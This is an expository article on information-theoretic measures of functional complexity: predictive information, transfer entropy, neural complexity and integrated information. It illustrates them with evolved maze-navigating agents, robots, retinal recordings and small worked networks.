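# Information-theoretic measures of functional complexity in trained agents and neural networks

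## What functional complexity means and where the measures come from

Functional complexity is the amount of organised information processing that a system needs to do what it does. Researchers in neuroscience, artificial life and machine learning try to measure it with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. They record the states of a system's parts over time (a robot's sensors, regions of a brain, the units of an artificial neural network) and compute, in bits, how much knowing the state of one part reduces uncertainty about another part or about what comes next. Early work applied such measures to models of the brain and to the sensors and motors of robots. More recent work applies them to the internal units of evolved controllers, recurrent networks and language models. Researchers hope to determine how much information a network processes,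 how much its parts work together, and whether it holds a model of its world.

A small simulated agent illustrates what a measure of functional complexity has to capture. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved controllers, the networks that turn sensor readings into actions, for an agent that has to pass through a series of walls, each with a single door at a random place. The agent has six on-off sensors, two motor bits and four internal bits. While it stands in a doorway, one sensor switches on if the next door is to the right and stays off if the next door is to the left or straight ahead. This signal disappears as soon as the agent leaves the doorway, so when it reaches the next wall, its sensors detect an obstacle but don't indicate which way to turn.

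The best controller from 64 evolutionary runs solved the problem with one internal bit, number 9. That bit goes to 0 if the door sensor is on and to 1 if the sensor is off. It feeds back into itself, so it keeps its value as the agent walks to the next wall, where a 0 sends the agent right and a 1 sends it left. What could someone compute from only a step-by-step record of the agent's twelve bits that would detect this memory?

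### Entropy, mutual information and a third variable

Entropy measures uncertainty about a single variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

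I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y. If two people look at the same fair coin, their readings share 1 bit; if each tosses a coin of their own, the readings share nothing. The quantity is symmetric, so it gives no hint of which variable influenced the other.

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

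I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditioning on a third variable can increase or decrease the information two variables share. The results of two independent fair coin tosses share 0 bits, but given whether they match, each result determines the other, so they share 1 bit. Two people's readings of the same coin toss share information, but they share none given the actual result.

In an idealised version of the maze, the next door is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the memory never fails. Let D be the earlier door signal, M the value of bit 9 on arrival at the next wall, S the sensor reading at that wall, and R the turn. The sensors read "wall" in either case, so S has no entropy and I(S;R) = 0. M shares 1 bit with R and 1 bit with D. Conditioning on S doesn't change the information shared by D and M, so I(D;M|S) = 1. This last quantity detects the memory because it measures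 the information about the past that the internal state carries beyond what the current input supplies.

The real agent's values are lower than these round ones because its gates are slightly random and the door is sometimes straight ahead. The larger problem is that the right internal bit and moment were chosen by hand for this calculation. An analyst who does not yet understand the controller has to compute over all the bits and time steps, and the memory may not be detectable in the total.

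### The loop, and the difference between structure and function

In any agent of this kind, the environment acts on the sensors, the sensors feed the hidden units (the internal elements that are neither sensors nor motors), and the hidden units drive the motors. The motors move the body, and the movement changes what the sensors receive next. Because this loop passes through the environment, two variables inside the agent can share information for reasons that have little to do with the wiring between them.

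Structural complexity, by contrast, is how many parts a system has and how intricately they connect. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, define "neural complexity" by the size and structure of an agent's network, while an older tradition in neuroscience uses the same term for a statistic of the network's activity. The difference matters because a count of parts includes those that don't contribute to function, as in the maze agent. Its best controller contained 17 logic gates, but only nine accounted for the working circuit. Three of its four internal bits still had connections at generation 49,000, but disabling them had no effect on performance.

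Measuring information instead of counting parts does not remove the problem. Aleksander and Gamez (2009) found this in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, where they trained a sheet of 9,604 simulated neurons to hold four photographs of famous faces as stable states. They then computed how much the network's arrival in one state narrows down the states it could have started from. When each neuron had 32 connections to random others, the network settled into one of the four faces, with about a quarter of all starting states leading to each, so arriving at a face gave log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When they instead connected each neuron to a square of 25 neighbours, the network settled from random starts into patchworks of several faces, with no patchwork repeated in 30 trials. Fewer starting states led to any given final state, so the value rose above 2 bits, even though the network had fewer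 connections and a worse memory. Aleksander and Gamez point out that the muddled states would be much less useful to a system with a task to do. They separate the information that comes from learned states from the information that the connection pattern produces by itself, but the value in bits does not distinguish the two.

### Origins: brains, time series and robots

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman introduced the older statistic, neural complexity, in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). They wanted one number to capture both the specialisation of local areas in the brains of higher vertebrates and the unity of perception and behaviour. They estimate how far the units in a group depart, on average, from statistical independence, and repeat this for groups of increasing size. Neural complexity is high when units are nearly independent in small groups but strongly dependent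 in large ones. It is low when all units are independent and also when they are fully synchronised, which gives the curve that *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes as an inverted U.

In simulations of the cortex, high neural complexity was associated with dense connections, strongly connected local groups, and links that run both ways. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* recounts later studies in which Tononi and Sporns rewired random networks little by little, keeping the versions with higher neural complexity. They ended up with modular networks like those that anatomists had found in the cortex of cats and macaques. So structure and function constrain each other, although they are different things to measure.

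A second line of work began with sequences of data rather than the brain. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, defined predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a time series. Their main concern was that complexity gets confused with randomness. The record of a million fair coin tosses has no description shorter than itself, so it counts as complex under some measures, even though the process that produced it is very simple. Its predictive information is zero because past tosses carry no information about future ones. A coin with two heads also has zero predictive information, because its outcome is never uncertain.

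They made the point with three chains of a billion elements, each element pointing up or down. In the first chain, one fixed rule linked each element to its neighbour. In the second, the strength of that link changed every 400,000 elements, and in the third, many links of different ranges changed at the same interval. The entropy of a stretch grew roughly in proportion to its length in all three chains, so it did not distinguish them. Subtracting the proportional part leaves the predictive information, which did differ between the chains. It stayed constant in the first, grew logarithmically in the second, and grew as a power of the length in the third, in line with how much an observer could learn by looking at longer stretches.

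Bialek and colleagues also gave a reason for organisms to care about predictive information. Acting takes time, so incoming data can help only if they bear on how the world will be when the action takes effect, and most of what an organism takes in over a long period does not. But predictive information describes a stream of data, so anyone who applies it to an agent has to decide whose past and whose future to use.

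Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, applied measures of this family to three robots: a fixed humanoid, a walking quadruped and a simulated machine on wheels. Each had a camera that turned towards coloured objects. Their earlier robot work had suggested that an agent's own movements add statistical order to its sensory input, and they tested this on the humanoid. In one condition it tracked a red ball normally. In the other, they replaced its live head commands with a recording of earlier ones, so the movements kept their usual statistics but no longer responded to the camera. During normal tracking, the centre of the image had lower entropy and higher mutual information between its points. Both effects were much weaker with the recording.

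They also computed transfer entropy, a conditional mutual information that measures how much one signal improves the prediction of another signal's next value beyond what the second signal's own past provides. In the intact loop, there was transfer entropy in both directions between the camera and the head motors, and it mostly disappeared in the broken loop. On the quadruped, transfer entropy changed as the robot learned. While red objects were rewarding, the flow from red-sensitive inputs to the head motors peaked at 0.449 bits. After the experimenters switched the reward to blue objects, the flow from red fell and the flow from blue rose to a peak of 0.412 bits.

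In one of their side experiments, the humanoid's ball jumped to a new place at regular intervals. The peak transfer entropy from camera to motors was 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 time steps and 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100, and there was no significant transfer when the ball never moved. The controller was the same throughout, so the sixfold difference came from the environment alone. This makes it hard to treat such a value as a property of the network.

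In 2008 Nihat Ay and colleagues studied a two-wheeled robot in an arena with obstacles. They found that its predictive information, the mutual information between its past and future sensor values, was highest when the robot both explored and responded to its surroundings. They proposed using this quantity both to describe a robot and as a goal for a robot to pursue. Other researchers used the same name for measures that pair different variables. The review *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) distinguishes a version that links motors to the next sensor readings, and so quantifies how actions change the perceived world, from one that links sensors to the next motor commands. The term alone therefore doesn't identify which variables someone has measured.

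### Why attention moved to hidden units

Most of the robot work concentrated on sensors and motors, but Lungarella and Sporns (2006) also included an internal map of visually striking locations. They found that this map shared at least as much directed information with the motors as the raw image did. *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks* (Seth and Edelman, 2004) computed neural complexity inside evolved controllers for a simulated head and eye, and reported that the measure can selectively reflect the dynamics behind rich adaptive behaviour.

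The maze agent illustrates the argument for measuring what happens inside an agent. The information that current sensors share with the next action covers everything the controller does only if the agent is purely reactive and has no memory. Edlund and colleagues consider the limiting case of an agent that navigates from memory alone. Any correlation between its present input and its next action would be accidental, so a sensor-to-motor measure would be near zero however well the agent navigated. They also consider a dreaming brain, whose inputs and outputs hardly vary and so can share almost no information, although the activity in between may be rich.

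A partial remedy is to compare the action with earlier sensor readings, and Edlund and colleagues allow that this version might do well. But the walls in the maze stand at varying distances, so no single delay would match every door signal to its turn. A long-delay correlation also wouldn't show where the information was held in the meantime, which could be a hidden unit, a motor bit that the controller reads back, or the agent's position in the world. The evidence for hidden units is also less clear than the theoretical case. In some runs, the simple sensor-to-motor measure followed performance well even though the agent used memory, and Edlund and colleagues say they do not know why.

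### The adaptation criterion

There were several measures of complexity but no agreed definition, so Edlund and colleagues needed an independent way to judge between the measures. They proposed that a good measure should rise as an agent adapts. In their view, a quantity that stays flat while an agent gets better at exploiting its environment is unlikely to reflect complex information processing. Biologists can rarely apply this test because they can rarely measure an organism's fitness directly, but in a simulation fitness is the agent's score. Edlund and colleagues also scored each controller on ten mazes it had not encountered before, so that they would not mistake lucky guesses for adaptation.

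The criterion applies only within one environment. Fitness means fit to a particular niche, so it makes no sense, in their example, to ask whether an elephant is fitter than an ant. The same restriction seems to apply to comparing two networks trained on different tasks.

It is also biased, as Edlund and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts only useful characters as complex. They think this is harmless for information measures because, in their view, information is always useful and anything useless should be called entropy. That may be fine as a definition, but in practice an analyst computes mutual information from recorded states, and nothing in the formula measures whether the agent benefits. The patchwork faces had a high value but little use. If the value rises during adaptation, part of the rise could come from wiring changes that do nothing for the task.

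The test is also fairly easy to pass. All six measures that Edlund and colleagues tried correlated positively with fitness, so the test can rank candidates but does not single one out. It can also lead to circular reasoning. If researchers choose a measure because it rises with performance, they cannot then present that correlation as a discovery about an agent. Edlund and colleagues hope that a measure that tracks fitness where fitness is known will also be usable where it is unknown. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the new case resembling the old one.

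### From a definition to a measurement

Measuring the functional complexity of the door-signal agent takes a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The first is which variables to include, because sensors and motors alone will leave out bit 9. The second is which quantity to measure, because what one unit carries about the past differs from what all the units carry only jointly. The third is which data to use, because bit 9 serves its function in the maze, and it is open to dispute whether the same network, cut off from the maze and fed random input, would reveal anything about that function.

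The controls come next. One can scramble the record to see what value chance alone would give, break the loop as Lungarella and Sporns did, or disable the bit and see how the agent's performance changes. It makes sense to ask what one can conclude from the number only after such controls. It is easy to defend the claim that bit 9 carries up to one bit about a doorway the agent has already left. Saying that the agent has a model of its maze is a much larger claim, and people who accept the first can still disagree about the second.

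## Predictive information, from sensors and motors to hidden units

There are at least five formulas for the predictive information of the maze agent. Each is the mutual information between earlier and later variables, and several papers use the same symbol, I_pred, for different formulas. For the same network, one formula can give 0 bits and another 2 bits. Below, S_t, M_t and R_t are the states of the sensors, hidden units and motors at time step t, and X_t is their joint state.

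### The past and future of one series

The definition from Bialek and colleagues needs only one stream of data. Take a stretch of length T that ends now and a stretch of length T′ that begins now. If the statistics of the stream don't drift, the entropy H of a stretch depends only on its length, and the past stretch carries this much information about the future one:

I_pred(T, T′) = H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′).

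Suppose a coin repeats its previous reading with probability 0.9. The first reading has an entropy of 1 bit, and each later one adds only 0.47 bits because the previous reading makes it fairly predictable. A stretch of T readings therefore has an entropy of about 0.47T + 0.53 bits. The subtraction in the formula cancels the terms in T and leaves 0.53 bits, whatever the lengths of the two stretches.

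The proportional part of the entropy cancels in this way for any stream, so Bialek and Tishby, in *Predictive Information*, describe predictability as a departure from proportional growth. The remainder must grow more slowly than the window. After 1,000 readings of the sticky coin, an observer has taken in about 470 bits, of which 0.53 help predict what comes next. Even for streams whose predictive information grows without limit, its share of the total falls towards zero, which Bialek and colleagues call a law of diminishing returns. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* extends the point to descriptions of data, where most of the algorithm needed to encode a long series describes details that are useless for prediction.

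The three growth rates that Bialek and colleagues found in their chains correspond to broader classes of process. Predictive information levels off for a periodic signal once the observer knows its phase, and for the sticky coin, where only the last reading helps predict the next. Logarithmic growth is typical of a stream that follows one fixed rule with K unknown parameters. The leading term after N observations is (K/2) log₂ N bits, so a coin of unknown bias yields about 5 bits after 1,000 tosses and 10 after a million. Power-law growth means that no finite set of parameters can describe the process, because longer records keep revealing structure that shorter ones could not.

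Written text seems to belong to the power-law class. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used four language models to measure how many fewer bits a passage takes to encode when the model has also read the preceding passage of equal length. This reduction grew as a power of passage length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. Doubling the length of both passages multiplied the reduction by roughly 1.5, and the growth showed no sign of levelling off. The growth weakened when they shuffled chunks of the earlier text but left the nearest chunk in place. They warn that the reduction is a proxy for the true mutual information and is not guaranteed to equal or bound it.

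Their exponents describe the text, although they were measured using language models. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) links predictive information directly to how such models learn. As an ideally trained model reads further into a stationary stream, its average loss per token falls towards a floor, the entropy rate. The predictive information is the sum of the excess over that floor across all tokens. For the sticky coin, the whole excess of 0.53 bits comes from the first reading.

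### Present and next sensor values in robots

A robot's sensors produce a stream too, and this was the quantity that Nihat Ay and colleagues took up in 2008. If the stream is a Markov process, meaning that its next value depends on the present value and nothing earlier, then the entire past says no more about the future than the present reading does. The definition shrinks to one time step:

I(S_t; S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) − H(S_{t+1}|S_t).

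The two terms are hard to maximize together, because the robot's sensor readings must be varied for the entropy to be high, but each reading must also follow fairly predictably from the one before. If the robot has stopped in front of a wall, its readings don't vary, and if its wheels turn at random, they may vary a lot but are mostly unpredictable. This is why Ay and colleagues' two-wheeled robot scored highest when it explored its arena while still reacting to obstacles.

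To use the measure as a goal, they derived a rule from a theoretical expression for the mutual information. The rule adjusts the controller step by step to raise the value. Estimating the value itself would take prohibitively long runs, but the linear case does not require it, because the form of the rule depends only on the dynamics of the robot and its surroundings, and the size of the mutual information affects only the speed of learning. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) later defined a time-local version for nonlinear systems whose statistics change.

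Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) applied the principle to chains of physically joined robots, with a separate controller for each segment. Maximising the predictive information per wheel made the chains' movement more coordinated. The controllers did not communicate with each other, so the coordination must have come through the bodies. This is useful for getting robots to organise themselves, but it complicates using predictive information to measure a controller, because the value also depends on the body and the environment.

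### Sensors now against motors next

For the maze agent, Edlund and colleagues use a different pair:

I_pred = I(S_t; R_{t+1}).

Sensor-to-motor predictive information measures how well the present input predicts the next action. The formula is credited to Bialek and colleagues and described as tested on a robot by Ay's group, but the 2001 definition concerns a single stream, and the robot measure compared sensor values with later sensor values. A sensor-to-sensor value can be high for a robot whose surroundings change smoothly, even if its motors don't respond to its sensors. It can also be near zero for a purely reactive agent in an unpredictable world, even when that agent's sensor-to-motor value is high.

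### Hidden activity against a future stimulus

Neuroscientists usually want to know how much information a system's internal activity carries about the world a moment later. This is the mutual information I(M_t; S_{t+Δ}), where M_t is the internal activity at time t and S_{t+Δ} is the stimulus after a delay Δ.

Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, measured predictive information in a salamander's retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. The stimulus was a dark bar that moved with some inertia while random forces pushed it. The cells' activity was most informative about where the bar had been some 80 milliseconds earlier, but it also carried information about where the bar was going.

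That alone is unsurprising, because the bar's past and future positions are correlated, so any record of the past carries some information about the future. Palmer and colleagues therefore calculated the maximum information about the future that a given number of bits about the past allows. To measure how much the cells carried, they generated a hundred different pasts leading into each of thirty futures. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past, which allows at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the group reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of that limit. With an error that wide, the group could still fall well short of the limit. They found a group near the limit for each of the 53 cells, though not every group they tried came close.

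They also compared the cells' activity with their own later activity, I(M_t; M_{t+Δ}), since the brain has access to the stimulus only through these cells. The two quantities can stand in for each other to some extent, and *Learning to make external sensory stimulus predictions using internal correlations in populations* (2017) treats the internal one as a useful proxy for the external one. Of four cells that carried a lot of information about past features of the stimulus, only two carried much about what came next.

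Artificial networks allow a similar measurement with full access to the hidden units. Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained recurrent networks to remove noise from sequences of notes in Bach's compositions. The training did not reward prediction. They then froze each network and fitted a linear readout to predict the next set of notes from the hidden units. They compared this readout with a linear model that received the current notes without noise, so the readout could outperform it only if the hidden units held useful information that a linear model could not extract from the current notes. The readout from a 64-unit network outperformed the linear model at moderate noise levels and roughly matched it at low ones.

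Gupta and Tabas report prediction error rather than bits, but their comparison follows the logic of a conditional mutual information, because it tests what the hidden units add once the current input is known. The tie at low noise counts against the possibility that the network won without memory, by combining the current notes in nonlinear ways. The low-noise networks were just as capable of nonlinear combinations, but memory was of little use to them because the current input was already clear.

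### The whole network, and a delay of one step

The remaining formula includes every recorded unit on both sides:

I_total = I(X_t; X_{t+1}).

This quantity measures how much of the network's present state carries over into its next one. For the twelve-bit maze agent, it cannot exceed 12 bits. It makes sense to include the motors because memory is not always stored in hidden units. The best maze controller also reads back its left-motor bit to keep moving in the same direction, and a controller from another run stores its memory in a feedback loop between bit 9 and both motors.

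A network of three units makes the differences concrete. The sensor S is a fair coin, tossed afresh at each step. The hidden unit M copies the sensor's previous value, and the motor R copies M's previous value:

M_{t+1} = S_t and R_{t+1} = M_t.

The motor's next state is the coin toss from one step ago, which is independent of the toss the sensor shows now, so I(S_t; R_{t+1}) = 0, even though earlier sensor states determine everything the motor does. The hidden unit completely determines the motor's next state, so I(M_t; R_{t+1}) = 1 bit. The whole network's next state has an entropy of 3 bits. The present state determines two of these bits, M_{t+1} and R_{t+1}, but not the next coin toss, so I(X_t; X_{t+1}) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

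The table repeats the calculation with the sticky coin in place of the fair one. The network is the same in both columns.

| Quantity | What it measures | Fair coin | Sticky coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I(past S; future S) | what the input's history says about its future | 0 | 0.53 |
| I(S_t; S_{t+1}) | the same, from the present reading alone | 0 | 0.53 |
| I(S_t; R_{t+1}) | how far the next action follows from the present input | 0 | 0.53 |
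| I(S_t; R_{t+2}) | the same, one step later | 1 | 1 |
| I(M_t; R_{t+1}) | what the hidden unit says about the next action | 1 | 1 |
| I(M_t; S_{t+1}) | what the hidden unit says about the next input | 0 | 0.32 |
| I(X_t; X_{t+1}) | how much of the whole state carries over | 2 | 1.47 |

With the fair coin, the network has 2 bits of "predictive information" in the whole-network sense, even though it can't predict its input at all. Mutual information is symmetric, so the total doesn't separate memory of past inputs from prediction of future ones.

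In the sticky column, the present reading still has no influence on the next action, so the sensor-to-motor value of 0.53 bits is not evidence of a direct reaction. The reading and the action are related only because the present reading usually equals the previous one. Slowly changing input could therefore hide the failure of a one-step measure, which may be part of why this measure followed performance in some maze runs that used memory. The hidden unit's 0.32 bits about the next input also come entirely from the coin. Once the present reading is known, the hidden unit adds no information about the next input. Separating prediction that comes from the input's own regularity from prediction that comes from the network takes further analysis.

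### Why the sensor-to-motor value can be zero

Edlund and colleagues' two limiting cases, the dreaming brain and the agent that navigates wholly from memory, score near zero for different reasons. The dreaming brain's inputs and outputs have very little entropy, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. The memory agent's sensors and motors may both vary, but if it follows a stored route, its next turn depends on where it is in the route and not on the current sensor reading. The delay network is a milder version of the memory agent, since its motor does depend on an input, but an earlier one.

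### Longer time lags and their cost

Comparing the action with earlier sensor readings works perfectly in the delay network, where I(S_t; R_{t+2}) is 1 bit. It takes almost no extra work there, because the delay is fixed and one extra lag is enough.

When the delay varies, as in the maze, it is safer to compare the next action with a whole window of past readings. A long enough window will include the door signal wherever it falls. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) proves for a single series that lengthening the past block never lowers the true predictive information. This is a property of mutual information, so it also holds when the later variable is a motor.

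Measuring predictive information over several sensor readings requires much more data. The maze agent has six sensor bits and two motor bits, so a single reading paired with an action has 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Two readings make 16,384 and three make just over a million. Edlund and colleagues ran each controller ten times in each of ten mazes, with 1,000 steps per run, for a total of 100,000 steps. Many combinations never occur in a real maze, so the problem is smaller than these counts suggest, but the growth is exponential and the agent may have to remember the door signal for more than three steps. Palmer and colleagues met the same limit in the retina, where about an hour of recording was enough to sample groups of up to seven cells. An analyst could use a much longer window by keeping only the door sensor and one motor bit, but that requires knowing in advance which bits matter.

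Counted the same way, the whole-network measure has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations, from twelve bits at the current step and twelve at the next. A window of four sensor readings already produces more. The whole-network count also stays the same however long the agent has to remember, because whatever it remembers internally is present in its state at every step. This is the better argument for recording the hidden units. Lagged sensor readings can recover a dependence on old input, but they can't account for activity that a brain generates without sensory input, as in dreaming.

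The whole-network measure also counts activity that has no effect on behavior. If the delay network had a fourth unit that switched between 0 and 1 at every step and connected to nothing else, I(X_t; X_{t+1}) would rise from 2 bits to 3, because the unit's present state would determine its next one. The motor would behave exactly as before. Of the six measures that Edlund and colleagues compared, this one followed fitness least closely, and such activity may be one reason.

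## Measuring how far units act as a whole

As the idle blinking unit showed, a network's total information can't distinguish units that work together from units that run separately. To measure how far units act as a whole, researchers compare the network with its parts. They have proposed many measures for this, and the same network can score high on one and zero or below on another.

### Dependence at a single moment

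The simplest comparison is multi-information, also known as total correlation:

T(X) = Σ_i H(X^i) − H(X).

Here X^i is the state of unit i and X is the joint state of the network. The sum is the entropy the network would have if its units were independent, and H(X) is the entropy it actually has, so T is zero when the units are independent. If ten units all display the same fair coin toss, their separate entropies add up to 10 bits, the joint entropy is 1 bit, and T is 9 bits. For two units, T equals their mutual information.

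Multi-information is highest when every unit does the same thing, which is not what Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted from a measure of brain complexity. They called this quantity "integration" and, as *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics* explains, defined their neural complexity in terms of it. One standard form, for a network of n units, is

C(X) = Σ_k [(k/n) T(X) − ⟨T⟩_k],

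where k runs from 1 to n and ⟨T⟩_k is the average multi-information of all groups of k units. If dependence grew in proportion to group size, a group of k units would have a multi-information of (k/n) T(X). Neural complexity adds up how far the real groups fall short of that line.

If four units all hold the same fair bit, the whole network has T = 3, each pair has T = 1 and each trio has T = 2. The shortfalls for subsets of one to four units are then 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so C is 1.5 bits. If the units instead form two pairs, each sharing its own fair bit, the whole network has T = 2 and each trio has T = 1. The average T over pairs is 1/3, because only two of the six possible pairs share a bit. C is then about 1.67 bits, which is higher than for the first network even though the two halves of the second are independent.

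Neural complexity is an average over many groupings, so it can be high even if one particular split divides the network into independent parts. It also doesn't measure how units affect each other over time. If two units copy each other's previous state, their states at any one moment can be independent, and then both T and C are zero. Later measures addressed this second limitation first.

### Dependence from one step to the next

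Let A^1, …, A^m be the parts of a network, with every unit in exactly one part. The synergistic information of Edlund and colleagues, which other researchers call whole-minus-sum information, is the information that the whole carries from one step to the next, minus what the parts carry separately:

SI = I(X_t; X_{t+1}) − Σ_j I(A^j_t; A^j_{t+1}).

A closely related quantity comes from Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*. They ask how far a network's present state narrows down the state it came from, and how much of that narrowing its parts achieve on their own. In the averaged form that Edlund and colleagues use, effective information across a partition is

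EI = Σ_j H(A^j_t | A^j_{t+1}) − H(X_t | X_{t+1}).

The last term is the uncertainty about the network's previous state given its whole present state. The sum adds up the uncertainty about each part's previous state given only that part's present state. EI is therefore the extra uncertainty from treating the parts separately.

The two quantities differ by a multi-information. Mutual information is an entropy minus a conditional entropy, so SI expands to

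SI = [H(X_t) − H(X_t | X_{t+1})] − Σ_j [H(A^j_t) − H(A^j_t | A^j_{t+1})].

Collecting the conditional entropies gives EI, which leaves

SI = EI − [Σ_j H(A^j_t) − H(X_t)].

The remaining bracketed term is the multi-information between the parts. It is zero if every state of the network is equally likely, as in Balduzzi and Tononi's calculation, where the experimenter imposes all possible starting states with equal weight. It is usually not zero in recorded activity, so Barrett and Seth (2011) adapted the measure to handle such data in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*.

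If every unit is a part of its own, the division is called the atomic partition, and EI across it is Φ_atom. The identity then becomes

Φ_atom = SI_atom + T(X).

Φ_atom therefore combines dependence across a time step with dependence at a single moment. Three pairs of binary units show how the terms behave. Each pair starts from a random state, and the probabilities are taken over many runs, because a single run of a deterministic pair only repeats itself.

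| Pair of units | I_total | SI_atom | T | Φ_atom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping: each copies the other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate: each copies itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked: both hold the same fair bit, and each copies itself | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the swapping pair, a unit's present state fully determines the other unit's next state but carries no information about its own. All 2 bits cross between the units, so splitting the pair loses all of that information. T is zero because the two states are independent at any one moment. The separate pair also carries 2 bits forward, but each unit keeps its own bit, so splitting the pair loses none of it. I_total is the same for both pairs.

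In the locked pair, only one bit carries forward, but both units hold it. The SI formula subtracts that bit once for each unit, giving 1 − 2 = −1. Adding back the 1 bit of multi-information brings Φ_atom to zero, as it should be if each unit accounts for its own past without the other.

SI can be negative, which seems odd for a measure of integration. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, suggest reading it as a net value, in which duplicated information counts against information that only the whole provides. A positive SI therefore shows that the whole carries information beyond its parts, but a negative or zero SI doesn't rule this out, because duplication may offset that information. Separating the two requires a finer decomposition into synergy and redundancy.

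Φ_atom is never negative, but it can be positive even when no information carries over from one step to the next. Suppose two units both display the result of one coin, tossed afresh at every step. Nothing carries over, so I_total and SI are both zero. The units always match, however, so T is 1 bit, and Φ_atom, the sum of SI and T, is also 1 bit. *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines* (Kanwal, Grochow and Ay, 2017) uses the general version of this case to show that Φ_atom can exceed the total information passing between two steps. This situation is common in embodied agents, because two sensors that respond to the same wall will vary together even if no connection runs between them. It is therefore safer to report SI and T alongside Φ_atom than to report Φ_atom alone.

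### The weakest partition

The atomic partition also can't show whether a network acts as a whole. Balduzzi and Tononi illustrate this with two swapping pairs that have no connection to each other. EI is 4 bits across the atomic partition, and also 4 bits across a division that puts one unit from each pair on either side. But EI is zero across a division between the pairs, because each pair's current state fully specifies its own previous state.

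They concluded that a measure of integration should use the division of the network that loses the least information, which they call the minimum information partition. Integrated information, Φ, is the effective information across that partition. For the two pairs, Φ is zero, even though together they carry 4 bits forward.

Simply choosing the partition with the lowest EI would nearly always mean cutting off a single unit. With all starting states equally likely, cutting off one binary unit can cost at most 2 bits, one for what it sends and one for what it receives. Cutting a twelve-unit network in half can cost up to 12. Partitions into many parts also tend to cost more than partitions into few. To compare them more fairly, Balduzzi and Tononi divide EI by a normalising factor before searching for the minimum:

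EI / [(m − 1) · min_j H_max(A^j)].

Here m is the number of parts, and H_max(A^j) is the largest entropy that part j could have, which for binary units is the number of units in it. In a one-way ring of six units, where each copies the unit behind it, the EI is 2 bits whether the partition cuts off one unit or divides the ring into two equal arcs. The normalised values are 2 and 2/3, so the search selects the equal arcs. The normalisation factor only determines the choice of partition, and Φ is the EI before normalisation, here 2 bits.

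Researchers still disagree about the normalisation step. Mediano and colleagues warn that normalising factors can make the results unstable. A slight change in a connection can change which partition is selected, and because Φ uses that partition's unnormalised value, it can jump even though the network has barely changed. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) separates two aims that normalisation mixes together. The first is to measure how far a network resists every possible division, which gives no reason to penalise uneven divisions, so the search should use raw values. The second is to find where a network naturally divides, which is a search for modules, and faster methods exist for that. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) keeps the normalisation but changes the factor to the number of possible connections between the parts.

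Balduzzi and Tononi developed Φ for integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information. But researchers can use the measures to characterise computational systems without accepting that claim.

### Disconnected units and the main complex

Φ is measured at a system's weakest link, so it is very sensitive to units that don't interact with the rest. In the delay network, a hidden unit copies the sensor's fair coin and the motor copies the hidden unit. Its Φ is 1 bit, because separating either the sensor or the motor from the other two units cuts a single link that carries 1 bit. If the idle blinking unit is added, Φ for the four units is zero. The blinker's past follows entirely from its own present state, so separating it from the other three units loses no information.

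A single independent unit would likewise bring the Φ of a network of any size to zero, however closely the other units worked together. The solution is to compute Φ for every subset of the units as well as for the whole network. Edlund and colleagues define a complex as a subset whose Φ is at least as high as that of any smaller subset inside it and higher than that of any larger set containing it. The main complex is the one with the highest Φ, written Φ_MC. In the delay network with the blinker, the main complex consists of the original three units and has a Φ of 1 bit, the same as before the blinker was added.

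The difference can be substantial in less artificial networks too. Edlund and colleagues give an example of a network with seven AND gates, which switch on only if both their inputs are on. Φ is 0.269 bits for the whole network and 1.327 bits for its five-unit main complex.

The main complex does not always contribute to the agent's behaviour, though. Suppose the delay network had two idle units instead of one, and these two copied each other. They would form a swapping pair with a Φ of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the working circuit, so they would be the main complex even though the motor never receives anything from them. Φ_MC shows where integration is strongest, but another kind of test, such as disabling those units, is needed to find out whether they affect behaviour.

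### What the search costs

The number of ways to partition a set of units grows faster than exponentially. Three units have 5 partitions, ten have 115,975, and sixteen have about 10 billion. Edlund and colleagues put the number at about 4.8 × 10^457 for the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Finding the main complex takes even more work, because every subset has its own partitions. The maze agent's twelve bits have about 4.2 million partitions as a whole, and about 27.6 million once all subsets are included. Edlund and colleagues limited the computation by calculating Φ_MC only once every 500 generations. Their fastest exact method could calculate Φ for up to 18 units.

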